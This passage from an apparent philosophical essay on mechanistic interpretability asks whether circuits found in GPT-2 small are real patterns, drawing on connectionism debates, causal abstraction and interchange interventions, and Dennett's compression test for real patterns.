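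In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich argued that Smolensky's own position leads to eliminativism. In the eighteenth century, Lavoisier explained heat as a fluid called caloric. The theory produced increasingly accurate predictions, but physicists eventually replaced it with one based on the motion of molecules and concluded that caloric didn't exist. Stich thought we would conclude the same about symbols if connectionist models proved better. He admitted that a new theory doesn't always abolish the objects of the old one, since Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's theory of the planets without showing that planets don't exist. Stich thought the old objects survive only if the new theory contains something we could identify with them. He thought networks had nothing like separate symbols, because retraining a network to change one answer adjusts weights throughout it.

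Researchers can now test this for particular networks. In GPT-2 small, altering the signal for a repeated name changes the model's answer. This suggests that "the signal that John is repeated" refers to something real in the network, like "planet" rather than "caloric", even if the three-step algorithm is wrong about exactly what the network does with the signal.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, in a commentary on Smolensky, objected to the demand for exact laws. He argued that a brain might not follow any formal model exactly, even at the level of units, and that without this demand the two approaches no longer contradict each other. He thought it more important to ask which level's generalizations help us understand cognition. Smolensky answered that exactness matters too, because it affects what researchers look for. They should look for the parts that carry out each rule, and if the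 rules are only approximate, they should also ask what the rules miss. Van Gulick's doubt about exact laws doesn't apply to GPT-2 small, whose arithmetic is exact, but his question about useful generalizations does.

Another commentary comes closest to defending realism about circuits. Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argued in reply to Smolensky that a symbolic theory could be only approximately true of people even if the brain really contained a symbolic system. We enter into a contract by signing our names, and the contract is as real as the signature. A brain might likewise manipulate symbols by running a network. An idealized specification would identify the type of system, and actual performance would usually fall short of that specification.

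This position is coherent, though it is harder to defend than the contract example suggests. The law defines what counts as entering into a contract, but there is no comparable standard for how far a network can depart from an algorithm and still count as running it.

### Where circuits fit

A circuit's attention heads are at the same level as the rest of the network's arithmetic. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) likewise places circuit studies at the implementation level, the lowest of Marr's three. The interpretation of a circuit is at a higher level. A circuit is therefore like one of Simon's rooms, and it is not independent if heads outside it affect what happens inside it. An interpretation is more like the logical rule G, and it is not closed if two sentences it describes identically lead to different results.

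The effect that Zhang and colleagues found for the object changing hands is evidence of both failures. Heads outside the circuit supply some of the information about the object, and replacing that information can change the answer even though the algorithm describes both sentences identically. Such cases are rare among the template sentences, so the three steps resemble Smolensky's approximate rules, except that nobody has worked out the conditions under which the steps hold.

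Attention can clean up a network's signals much as logic gates do, though nothing forces a network to work this way. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names. The first name's share is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. If d falls from 8 to 7, the share barely changes, from 99.97% to 99.91%, but if d falls from 1 to 0, it drops from 73% to 50%. A head therefore absorbs small disturbances when d is far from zero and passes them on when d is near zero. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the S-Inhibition Heads' name and place signals are roughly additive, which suggests that later heads treat these signals as continuous quantities rather than bits.

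### Whether features could form a closed level

Some researchers have hoped that features would provide a neater level than heads do. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised this hope in 2024, calling it the strong feature hypothesis. On this hypothesis, everything a network computes is an interaction among features, which are directions in activation space with meanings people can understand. The real network is supposed to be a messy approximation of an ideal network of neat features, and anything the features don't capture is supposed to act like noise. If that were true, the features would form a nearly closed level.

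Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but thinks this is weak evidence that they represent everything that way. A chess-playing network may have no feature for the rule about how knights move. Its knowledge of the rule may consist entirely in how its parts respond to different positions, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. If using a rule always required an explicit representation of it, the network would need a second representation to use the first, a third to use the second, and so on without end. Other features might be explicit but make no sense on their own. For instance, a variable that counts the steps in a loop is hard to understand without understanding the loop.

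Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. It may choose a move because the search favoured it, without representing any reason for the choice. This is a good argument against expecting a list of features to explain everything. But AlphaZero runs a tree search, and the search algorithm describes it accurately even though no single feature corresponds to the search. A network could similarly lack neat features and still have a closed level, which we would have to describe in other terms.

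In the discussion that followed, one reader asked how an experiment could distinguish a network with uninterpretable features from one that isn't made of features. Someone suggested looking for a structure that clearly does some of the computing but doesn't fit the hypothesis. Researchers had already found features that need more than one dimension. Smith noted that defenders could still rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

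Another reader compared features to quasiparticles in physics. In some semiconductors, for example, engineers describe the current as a flow of positive "holes", although a hole is only a missing electron. Smith rejected the comparison because a feature is supposed to represent something and a hole isn't. The comparison still helps explain closure. Engineers can rely on holes because equations about holes predict how they will behave. Features from sparse autoencoders don't yet meet that standard, since the activity they leave out also affects what the network does next. In a later review, Smith said the original criticism should have been more confident, and described sparse autoencoders as more useful for exploring a network than for finding its true variables.

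### How to recognise a nearly closed circuit

The equation for logic gates suggests a test. For the indirect object circuit, the higher-level state might be which name is repeated and where. Researchers would collect sentences that share this state but differ in other ways, such as the object or the setting, and check whether the circuit's next state is the same for all of them. They would also have to change the state and check that the next one changes as the algorithm predicts. Without this second check, a description with only one state, "the network is running", would pass because it is perfectly closed, even though it doesn't describe how the network chooses a name.

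GPT-2 small comes close to passing if we look only at its final choice of name, since it gets only about 0.9% of the template sentences wrong. Given two of those sentences at random, it would get one right and the other wrong only about 1.8% of the time. But the algorithm specifies steps, so the agreement would have to hold at each step as well as at the end. Small differences between the sentences would also have to shrink, or at least not grow, from one group of heads to the next.

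The level would also have to stay closed when researchers replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from another sentence in the same higher-level state. Zhang and colleagues ran a test close to this when they replaced the information about the object. They ran it on cases where the model had made mistakes, so the result shows where the level fails to stay closed but not how often. Researchers could measure how often by making the same replacement in a random sample of sentences.

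## Approximate causal abstraction

An algorithm that describes a network should predict what the network does both when it runs normally and when researchers change its internal state. The theory of causal abstraction turns this requirement into a definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to make precise Chalmers's idea that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's. Their definition is exact, but graded versions of it measure how closely a network matches an algorithm.

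### Two maps between a network and an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are activations and the rules come from the weights. In an algorithm, a variable might be "which name is repeated". Running a model means setting its inputs and computing the other variables in order. Intervening means overriding a variable's rule, usually by holding it at a fixed value, and computing the rest as usual.

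Call the network L (for low-level) and the algorithm H (for high-level). Two maps connect them. The first, τ, translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, so that a certain pattern of activations might become "John is repeated". The second, ω, translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Overwriting those activations might become "set the repeated name to Mary". The maps must satisfy

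τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. This is the condition for logic gates again, except that it now has to hold under interventions too. The maps can leave some network states and interventions untranslated, but a single failure among the rest is enough to break the equation.

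Geiger and colleagues build the maps in two steps. The first is a translation, which redescribes the network in new variables without losing any information. Suppose one neuron holds x + y and another holds x − y. Half their sum is x, although neither neuron holds x by itself. To raise x by 1 and leave y alone, we raise both neurons by 1.

In the second step, constructive abstraction, we sort the new variables into non-overlapping groups, match each group with one variable of the algorithm, and ignore the rest. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if some permitted translation, followed by some grouping, satisfies the equation. Geiger and colleagues don't specify which translations to permit.

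Trained networks usually need the translation step. In earlier work, Geiger's group trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They could match groups of neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm only after rotating the activations, which mixes neurons much as x + y and x − y mix x and y.

### A small network worked by hand

The obvious algorithm for that task has three steps:

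1. Check whether the first two inputs are the same.
2. Check whether the last two inputs are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if the two verdicts agree and "no" if they don't.

The input (1, 1, 0, 0) gets "yes" because both pairs match, and (1, 0, 0, 1) gets "yes" because neither does. But (1, 1, 0, 1) gets "no" because only the first pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues also give a network with hand-picked weights that carries out these steps without any need for a translation. Each of its units outputs zero if its total input is negative. The first layer has one unit for x₁ − x₂ and one for x₂ − x₁. At least one of these is always zero, and together they add up to the size of the first difference, p = |x₁ − x₂|. Two more units do the same for the second pair, giving q = |x₃ − x₄|. The next layer computes p, q and the gap between them, and the output unit combines these:

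y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The network's answer is "yes" if y is zero and "no" if y is positive. (The weights of 0.99 have to be negative, as they are in the formula for a larger version of this network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*. With +0.99, the network would get every input wrong in which both pairs differ.) If all the inputs are 0 or 1, there are four cases:

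| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

All four answers are right, but that doesn't show that the network takes the three steps. To show that, we need interchange interventions, in which we run the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its variables to the values they would have on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), for which the answer is "no", and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the source, the first two units hold 1 and 0. If we put those values into the base run, p becomes 1 while q stays at 1, so y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes".

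The algorithm predicts the same change. It takes the verdict "different" for the first pair from the source and keeps the verdict "different" for the second pair from the base, so the two verdicts match. The network and the algorithm also agree on every other swap of this kind, because later layers depend on the first pair only through p, which is 0 or 1 depending on the verdict. The network therefore implements the three steps exactly on these inputs.

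Now let the inputs be any real numbers. Suppose both pairs differ, so that the right answer is "yes", and suppose p is the larger difference. The network wrongly answers "no" if

p − q > 0.99(p + q), which simplifies to p > 199q.

With the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), for example, p is 250 times q, so y is 0.996 − 0.99396, or about 0.002, and the network wrongly answers "no". If the third input were 0.01, p would be 100 times q and the answer would be right. The network makes no other mistakes. When both pairs match, y is zero, and when only one pair matches, y is 1% of the other pair's difference, which is positive.

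### Worst-case and average error

The usual measure of an inexact match is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source inputs are always identical, the interventions have no effect, and the measure reduces to how often the network and the algorithm agree in normal use. When the inputs differ, the measure also tests the algorithm's intermediate steps, which the faithfulness ratio for circuits does not test.

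This is one of many possible measures. To define one, researchers must choose how to measure the distance between two states, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a crude model of addition that rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 27 + 38, it gives 20 + 30 = 50, whereas the true sum, 65, rounds down to 60. The model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If all pairs are equally common, the average error is 4.5. It is 10 if the numbers always end in 9, and zero if they are always multiples of ten.

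*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the worst case, which is the largest distance between the two sides of the equation across every permitted intervention in every possible circumstance. If that distance is no more than α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction of the low-level one. An α of zero gives the exact definition. For the crude adder, α is 10 regardless of which sums people do.

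They also define other measures of error, because the worst case can be too strict. One averages over circumstances but still takes the worst intervention. Another gives the probability that the error exceeds some threshold, for people who don't mind small errors. A third is for interventions that can be carried out in many ways, and it weights each way by how likely it is. For example, we could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this method would get little weight because people don't heat rooms that way.

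Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance to the researcher, who might give no weight to a variable that doesn't interest them. Their running example is a model of El Niño that reduces maps of wind and sea temperature to a few categories. A climate scientist can reasonably choose which errors matter for a forecast, but it is less clear who should choose the distance when the question is which algorithm a network runs.

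The same-or-different network shows how much depends on the choice. Let the distance be 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't. On inputs of 0 and 1, both the worst-case and the average error are zero. On real-valued inputs, the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible. The average error could be almost anything:

- If we draw all four numbers at random between 0 and 1, the network departs from the algorithm about 0.67% of the time.
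- If we make half of the pairs match and draw the rest at random, this falls to about 0.17%, because the network only goes wrong when both pairs differ.
- If one difference is always a thousand times the other, the network is always wrong.

The figure of 0.67% is also less impressive than it looks. Two numbers drawn at random are practically never equal, so the right answer is almost always "yes", and the rule "always answer yes" would describe the network equally well. Unless the test inputs include cases where rival algorithms disagree, a high average is weak evidence about which of them the network runs. Interventions can be uninformative in the same way. If half of the pairs match, swapping in the first verdict from a random source changes the correct answer only half of the time, so swapping a part of the network that had no effect would still score 50%.

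A small error in the activations can produce a large error in the algorithm. Beckers and colleagues prove that if we approximate the low-level system to within α and then abstract exactly, the final error can be as large as kα, where k measures how much the abstraction magnifies differences. In the small network, rounding a difference of 0.004 down to zero barely changes the activations, but it changes a result from "different" to "same". A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations closely could similarly lose a small difference that the algorithm depends on.

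### The simple algorithm and the algorithm with exceptions

Under the exact definition, the small network does not implement the three steps on real-valued inputs, however rare its mistakes are. Geiger and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two different objects put a network into the state it normally has for two identical ones, and it gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception built into one of its variables would match the network perfectly, though we would more naturally say that the network misrepresents the objects as the same. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, the network implements the algorithm with the exception and "not (strictly speaking)" the simple one.

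This is the central difficulty in saying that GPT-2 small removes repeated names. The exact definition rules out the three-step algorithm because the network makes rare errors. To meet the definition, an algorithm would have to reproduce those errors and also match the network under interventions.

Geiger and colleagues suggest several reasons why somemight still prefer the simple algorithm. One is that the network may be moving towards it, for example because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and adjusts the network to remove it. Researchers could test this by training the network further and seeing whether the exceptions disappear. But a network that will implement an algorithm after more training doesn't implement it yet. This reason also doesn't apply to GPT-2 small, because its weights are fixed.

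Another reason to attribute an approximate algorithm to a network is that the algorithm is simple. Simplicity alone only makes a description more convenient. It would have some bearing on whether the description is true if training favoured simple solutions, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks generalise in ways that fit principles of compression. That is a good reason to expect a simple algorithm before seeing how a network handles an input, but not to keep attributing the algorithm to the network after seeing it behave differently.

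They also suggest that simpler algorithms may be better for predicting new cases. Whether a prediction comes true depends on the network, so this reason concerns truth as well as usefulness. But it doesn't favour the simple algorithm over the same algorithm with a list of known exceptions. The two make identical predictions on untested inputs, and the one with the list does better on tested inputs. The case for leaving out the list must therefore rest on description length, since the list makes the description longer without improving predictions for new cases.

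Sometimes the exceptions follow a rule, and then the exact account predicts better. On real numbers, the small network answers "no" if one difference is more than 199 times the other, and "yes" otherwise. This rule covers every case, including those where a difference is zero, and it predicts mistakes on untested inputs. The network is comparing the sizes of two differences, which on inputs of 0 and 1 happens to give the same result as comparing two verdicts. Dismissing the errors as noise around the three-step algorithm would hide this.

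For GPT-2 small, nobody has yet worked out a full rule of this kind, so the known exceptions remain mostly a list.

Finally, many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. If we always chose the algorithm that fits perfectly, the exceptions would become part of what each state means, and no network could ever misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues infer that talk of misrepresentation seems to depend on prioritizing some less accurate abstractions. That seems right, but it is only a claim about what such talk requires, so someone could accept it and conclude that we should be more reluctant to say that networks represent things.

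### When every algorithm fits

The definition also has the opposite problem, because it can accept far too much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we permit any translation at all, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task. The proof covers interchange interventions, including swaps built on earlier swaps, and it relies on five assumptions:

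- We could in principle list all the possible inputs, as we can with strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so its normal outputs agree with the algorithm's.

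The authors consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks, though they admit that the second and third can fail. The proof uses the fact that a complicated enough translation can work as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in a layer, so the translation can assign to that pattern whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. The spare neurons carry the remaining information forward. When an intervention produces a combination that never occurs naturally, the translation can map it to activations that lead to the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

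A smaller example from Geiger and colleagues shows how we can use a translation to identify a step that a system seems not to take. In this example, a circuit checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs. It never checks the second pair on its own. But the first verdict and the final answer together determine the second verdict, so we can define the second verdict as a new variable. Under this translation, the circuit implements all three steps. The interventions become strange, however, because to change the first verdict and leave the second alone, we also have to rewrite the rule by which the circuit computes its final answer.

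The theorem applies only if the network and the algorithm agree on every input, so it doesn't cover the simple three-step algorithm and GPT-2 small. With unrestricted translations, that algorithm therefore doesn't meet the definition, even though it is a nearly correct account of the network, but any contrived algorithm that reproduces all of the network's answers, including its mistakes, does if the theorem's other assumptions hold.

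Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem by including some networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, whose one internal variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible non-linear translation, trained to make the interventions succeed, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of almost 100% even in models with random weights. On the same-or-different task, the accuracy was over 80% in a network with random weights.

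A network with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the trained translation must have supplied much of the computation. It could do this only because the base and source inputs usually differed. When they are the same, the intervention leaves the activations unchanged and the network gives its usual, often wrong, answer. A high score from interventions is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how well the network does the task without them.

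The obvious remedy is to permit only linear translations, such as rotations. Each layer of a transformer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so the next layer can easily extract any information that a rotation can isolate. The experiments give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy under a linear translation rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas accuracy under the most flexible translation was almost perfect from the start.

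Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but could not justify the restriction formally. Even a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. The restriction could also exclude real variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and no rotation separates the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but researchers may not have found one by then. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a strict limit on translations may miss what the network does, while a loose one lets any algorithm fit.

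Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They keep the permissive definition as a minimal notion of implementation but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They argue that a good explanation should also cover inputs beyond those used to find it. For example, if a child who compares shapes and faces uses the three steps, we should expect the child to manage a new version of the task with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails, the variable we labelled "same" meant at most "same shape or same face".

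If almost every network implements every algorithm with the right outputs, the realist's claim that a network implements one of them is true but trivial. Testing whether a translation found on some inputs carries over to others is more promising. Geiger and colleagues tie explanation to people's goals, but the result of this test doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, where its accuracy was low. The translation had carried over to new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends heavily on how different the new inputs are from the old ones.

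### Swaps that work through the wrong pathway

Linear translations can mislead even in a network that does its task well. Sutter and colleagues describe how Makelov and others (2024) showed that an intervention can change a network's answer by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the intended feature.

Suppose a neuron a is +1 when the right name is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but nothing later in the network uses it. A second neuron, b, is always 0 in normal use. If b were positive, later layers would favour "Mary", and if it were negative, they would favour "John". The network chooses the name by another route, so neither neuron contributes to its answers.

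A search for the variable "right name" might nevertheless pick out the diagonal direction, which combines a and b equally. Take a base sentence about John, where (a, b) = (−1, 0), and a source about Mary, where (a, b) = (1, 0). To swap along the diagonal, we change only the part of the base state that lies in that direction:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and if its effect is strong enough, the network's answer changes to "Mary", as the algorithm predicts. The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and the answer "John". Interchange intervention accuracy could be perfect even though the network never uses this pathway without an intervention.

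In this example, ablating both neurons would expose the mistake, because the network's normal answers wouldn't change. Real cases are harder, since a pathway may be idle on some inputs and active on others. Defenders of the method have replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating it, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how we define causation. On some definitions, b does have the power to cause the answer "Mary". But the claim that a network runs an algorithm is about what produces its answers in normal use, and b doesn't produce any of those answers if its power is never used.

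### Combining partial algorithms

Trained networks often get intermediate scores, which are hard to interpret. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) asks whether an analysis in which 70% of interventions succeed is mostly right or could be completely misleading. We can't tell from the score alone. If swaps succeed exactly when the algorithm describes both inputs, a score of 70% means it describes about 84% of inputs, since 0.84 squared is roughly 0.7. If the task has two possible answers and an ineffective swap would succeed half the time, 70% is only 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

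An earlier approach was to look for inputs on which the algorithm fits perfectly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks (2021)* took 1,000 examples from a language task and linked two of them if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. It then measured the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar and colleagues think this approach is too rigid, because a single failed swap prevents two examples from being linked.

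They propose describing a network with several algorithms, each for its own share of the inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested whether each layer still held the three numbers separately, held the sum of two of them, or held the total. The numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. Between those layers, the only account that fitted perfectly was the trivial one that the activations contain enough information to determine the total. Of the partial sums, that of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

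A combined model assigns each input to one of these accounts, and any input that no informative account fits goes to the trivial one. Pîslar and colleagues imagine a network that adds the first two numbers first if the first number is at most 3, the last two first if it is between 4 and 6, and all three at once if it is larger. They call the share of inputs assigned to informative accounts the strength of the hypothesis. Strength usually has to fall as the required accuracy rises, and assigning every input to the trivial account gives perfect accuracy but zero strength.

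Combining accounts improved this trade-off, most clearly on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated short logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)". When the researchers required perfect accuracy, no single account covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, the single accounts and the combinations all covered every input.

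Some improvement was expected, because a combination has more freedom to fit than any of its parts. A search chose the assignments after seeing which swaps had succeeded. It scored each account only on swaps between inputs assigned to that account, so the results don't show what happens when researchers swap activity between inputs that supposedly use different strategies. In the imagined example, the size of the first number determines the strategy, so anyone could predict how the network would add three numbers they hadn't tried. The search produced only a list of which inputs belong to which account, and with 64 inputs, that list is a large part of the description.

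## Real patterns

A simple algorithm with a list of exceptions can match a network perfectly, but if the list is almost as long as a record of everything the network did, the algorithm has contributed little. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used this idea to test whether a pattern is real, and applied it to beliefs. People predict one another's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires, although nobody has found a belief in a brain. Philosophers usually concluded that beliefs are either concrete things in the head or fictions, but Dennett argued that they are real patterns in behaviour. Under his test, an inexact description can still pick out something real, which is what a realist about circuits needs.

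### A bar code with noise

Dennett's example is a set of six images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, to make five black squares. Random noise then changed some of the dots, from about 1% in the cleanest image to 50% in the worst, where no trace of the squares remains.

Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of one of these images. We could send a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits whatever the image looks like. Or we could send the rule for the squares and a list of the dots that break it. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

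The cost of the list depends on the amount of noise. If a share p of the dots in a 10,000-dot image break the rule, and they do so at random, the most efficient list takes about

10,000 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the list | Bits left to state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 808 | 9,192 |
| 10% | 4,690 | 5,310 |
| 25% | 8,113 | 1,887 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0 |

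A rule passes the test if we can state it in fewer bits than the last column allows. If the bar code takes 100 bits to state, it passes at 25% noise and at 40%, where the limit is about 290 bits. It fails at 45%, where the limit is 72. A 2,000-bit rule passes at 10% and fails at 25%. A description can therefore be wrong about a quarter of the data and still capture a real pattern, but a longer description has to be more accurate.

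Ordinary image files also compress less as they get noisier. In an illustration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, which Geometry Matters reproduces, six checkerboard images of 65 KB each compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as noise increases.

The list also has to use an efficient code that gives the whole set of positions at once. Giving the position of one dot out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so listing 1,000 positions separately would take more bits than the bit map.

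Often we don't need the list of exceptions. Dennett points out that "bar code with 25% noise" is enough for some purposes, and that for others we can ignore the noise altogether. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* adds that randomness has a very short description if we only want to reproduce its statistics, since we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. An error rate is enough if we want to know how often GPT-2 small picks the right name, but to know why it answered "Courtney" we need the exceptions themselves, and so a longer description.

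### Gliders and stray debris

The bar code has only one level of description. For a case with several, Dennett turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. One rule determines everything that happens. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off.

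Some arrangements of cells are worth naming. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. We can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal. It would take 16 million updates to get the same result by applying the rule to every cell of a 200 by 200 grid. Another arrangement, an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Gliders and eaters can serve as parts of a general-purpose computer. If such a computer were playing chess, an observer who knew this could predict its next state by looking for a good move.

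These predictions are risky because a glider keeps going only if nothing hits it, whereas the rule for cells has no exceptions. Stray debris can break the glider, and the debris is made of cells that follow the same rule. Similarly, GPT-2 small's output of "Courtney" is an exception to its usual pattern for predicting names, but ordinary attention heads produce that output.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science in general because it has a known bottom level and only one kind of data. Scientists usually accept that an object is real when several kinds of evidence agree. The last doubters accepted atoms after independent methods of counting them gave matching answers. A neural network also has a known bottom level, but researchers can examine its parts in more than one way. Wang and colleagues looked at where the Name Mover Heads attend,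 separately tested what they copy, and intervened on the signals they receive. The agreement among these results is better evidence for the heads' role than any single score.

### Stricter definitions

Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross proposed a stricter definition in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. McAllister quotes and criticises the definition in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026). It says that a real pattern must be projectible, which means it supports predictions about cases outside the data in which it was found. The pattern must also have an encoding with less "logical depth" than the bit map. Logical depth is roughly the computing time needed to generate the data from a very short description. Finally, there must be no other real pattern with lower logical depth from which a physically possible device could make the same predictions.

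The three-step algorithm for finding "Mary" may not meet this last condition if the data are only the names that GPT-2 small outputs, because the rule "output the name that occurs once" makes the same predictions without intermediate steps. The steps become indispensable only if we also want to predict what happens inside the network, or how its answers change when researchers interfere with it.

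In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) gives a looser standard, which he calls Dennett's criterion. Whether a pattern is real depends on the usefulness of theories that refer to it, particularly how much they explain and how reliably they predict. His example is a sealed box of fluid containing about 10²⁴ atoms. A description of every atom doesn't mention a fluid, but without fluid dynamics nobody could calculate or explain much of what happens in the box. By this criterion, the fluid is real even though it isn't something additional to the atoms.

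### Whether compression shows that a pattern is real

The length of a description depends on the language we use. For example, we could name one noisy image "F" and send a single letter. Dennett answers that the name must belong to a system that can describe any image, and a system that names every possible 900-dot image needs names as long as the bit map. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two programming languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This limit doesn't grow with the data, but it can be large compared with a small data set. The language should therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the data, or the total should include the definitions of special terms such as "Name Mover Head", which is short only for people who already know what it means.

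McAllister thinks the test can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern we like and whatever remains after we subtract it, and the remainder may have causes of its own. His example is how oceanographers account for sea level around the world. The Earth's rotation makes the sea surface an ellipsoid, about 20 km further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles. The ellipsoid leaves out a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, which comes from variations in gravity, and smaller differences caused by tides, currents and winds. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world.

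He is right that a remainder can contain further patterns, as the errors of the indirect object circuit do, but that doesn't mean every pattern passes Dennett's test. A 10,000-dot pattern chosen at random would match an unrelated image on about half of the dots. Using it to describe the image would save almost no bits, and the pattern itself would take about 10,000 bits to state. Compressible data are also rare. In any fixed code, fewer than one in 500,000 possible images have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the bit map.

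The test is also too easy because a weak regularity will pass if there are enough data. If 51% of an image's dots are black, a description that uses this fact saves about 3 bits for 10,000 dots, but almost 2,900 for ten million. Likewise, an interpretation only slightly better than chance could pass if researchers tried it on enough sentences. How much a description saves, and how this compares with other descriptions, is more informative than the fact that it saves something.

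McAllister also argues that compression is a poor guide to causes. Suppose a real structure produces the pattern that best compresses the results of one experiment. If other causes change, a pattern with no particular cause could compress the new results better, even though the original structure is still there. This is a good objection to using compression as the only test of what a network's heads are doing. His objection to projectibility is weaker. He says that predictions on new data show only how noisy a pattern is in that data, and that any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. But chance is not an arbitrary limit, because a pattern that does no better than chance on new data has lost its predictive value.

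These tests may still seem to establish only that a pattern is useful. Wallace raises this worry about his own criterion, since scientists would use a pattern in the same way whether or not they called it real. His answer relies on the mathematics connecting small-scale and large-scale descriptions. Given some assumptions, physicists can derive the equations for a fluid from the equations for its atoms, which shows that certain large-scale quantities approximately follow laws of their own. That is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, although the words we choose to describe it may. For GPT-2 small, the equivalent would be a derivation of the three steps from its weights, which is still missing.

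Millhouse replies differently in *Really Real Patterns* (2022). According to the Santa Fe Institute, he thinks compressibility alone isn't enough to judge how real a pattern is. He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. This makes the pattern's reality depend more on the system and less on our interests, though it remains a matter of degree.

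Millhouse's criterion helps with the problem that a flexible enough translation can make a network implement almost any algorithm. The translations that Sutter and colleagues trained to find an algorithm in networks with random weights were themselves large programs, so by his standard they are poor evidence that the networks had the pattern. Limiting researchers to linear translations doesn't by itself guarantee a short interpretation. Specifying a direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional vectors takes about 6,100 bits at 8 bits per number, while identifying one of its 144 attention heads takes just over 7 bits.

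### Counting the bits for a circuit

To apply these tests to a network, we have to decide what the data are. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the parameters it uses on an input, and of its computation. Interpretability researchers want a short description of the computation, but most methods shorten the description of the activations or the parameters as a proxy. The network's outputs are another possible set of data, and the easiest to work with.

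Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use a standard formula for the total:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

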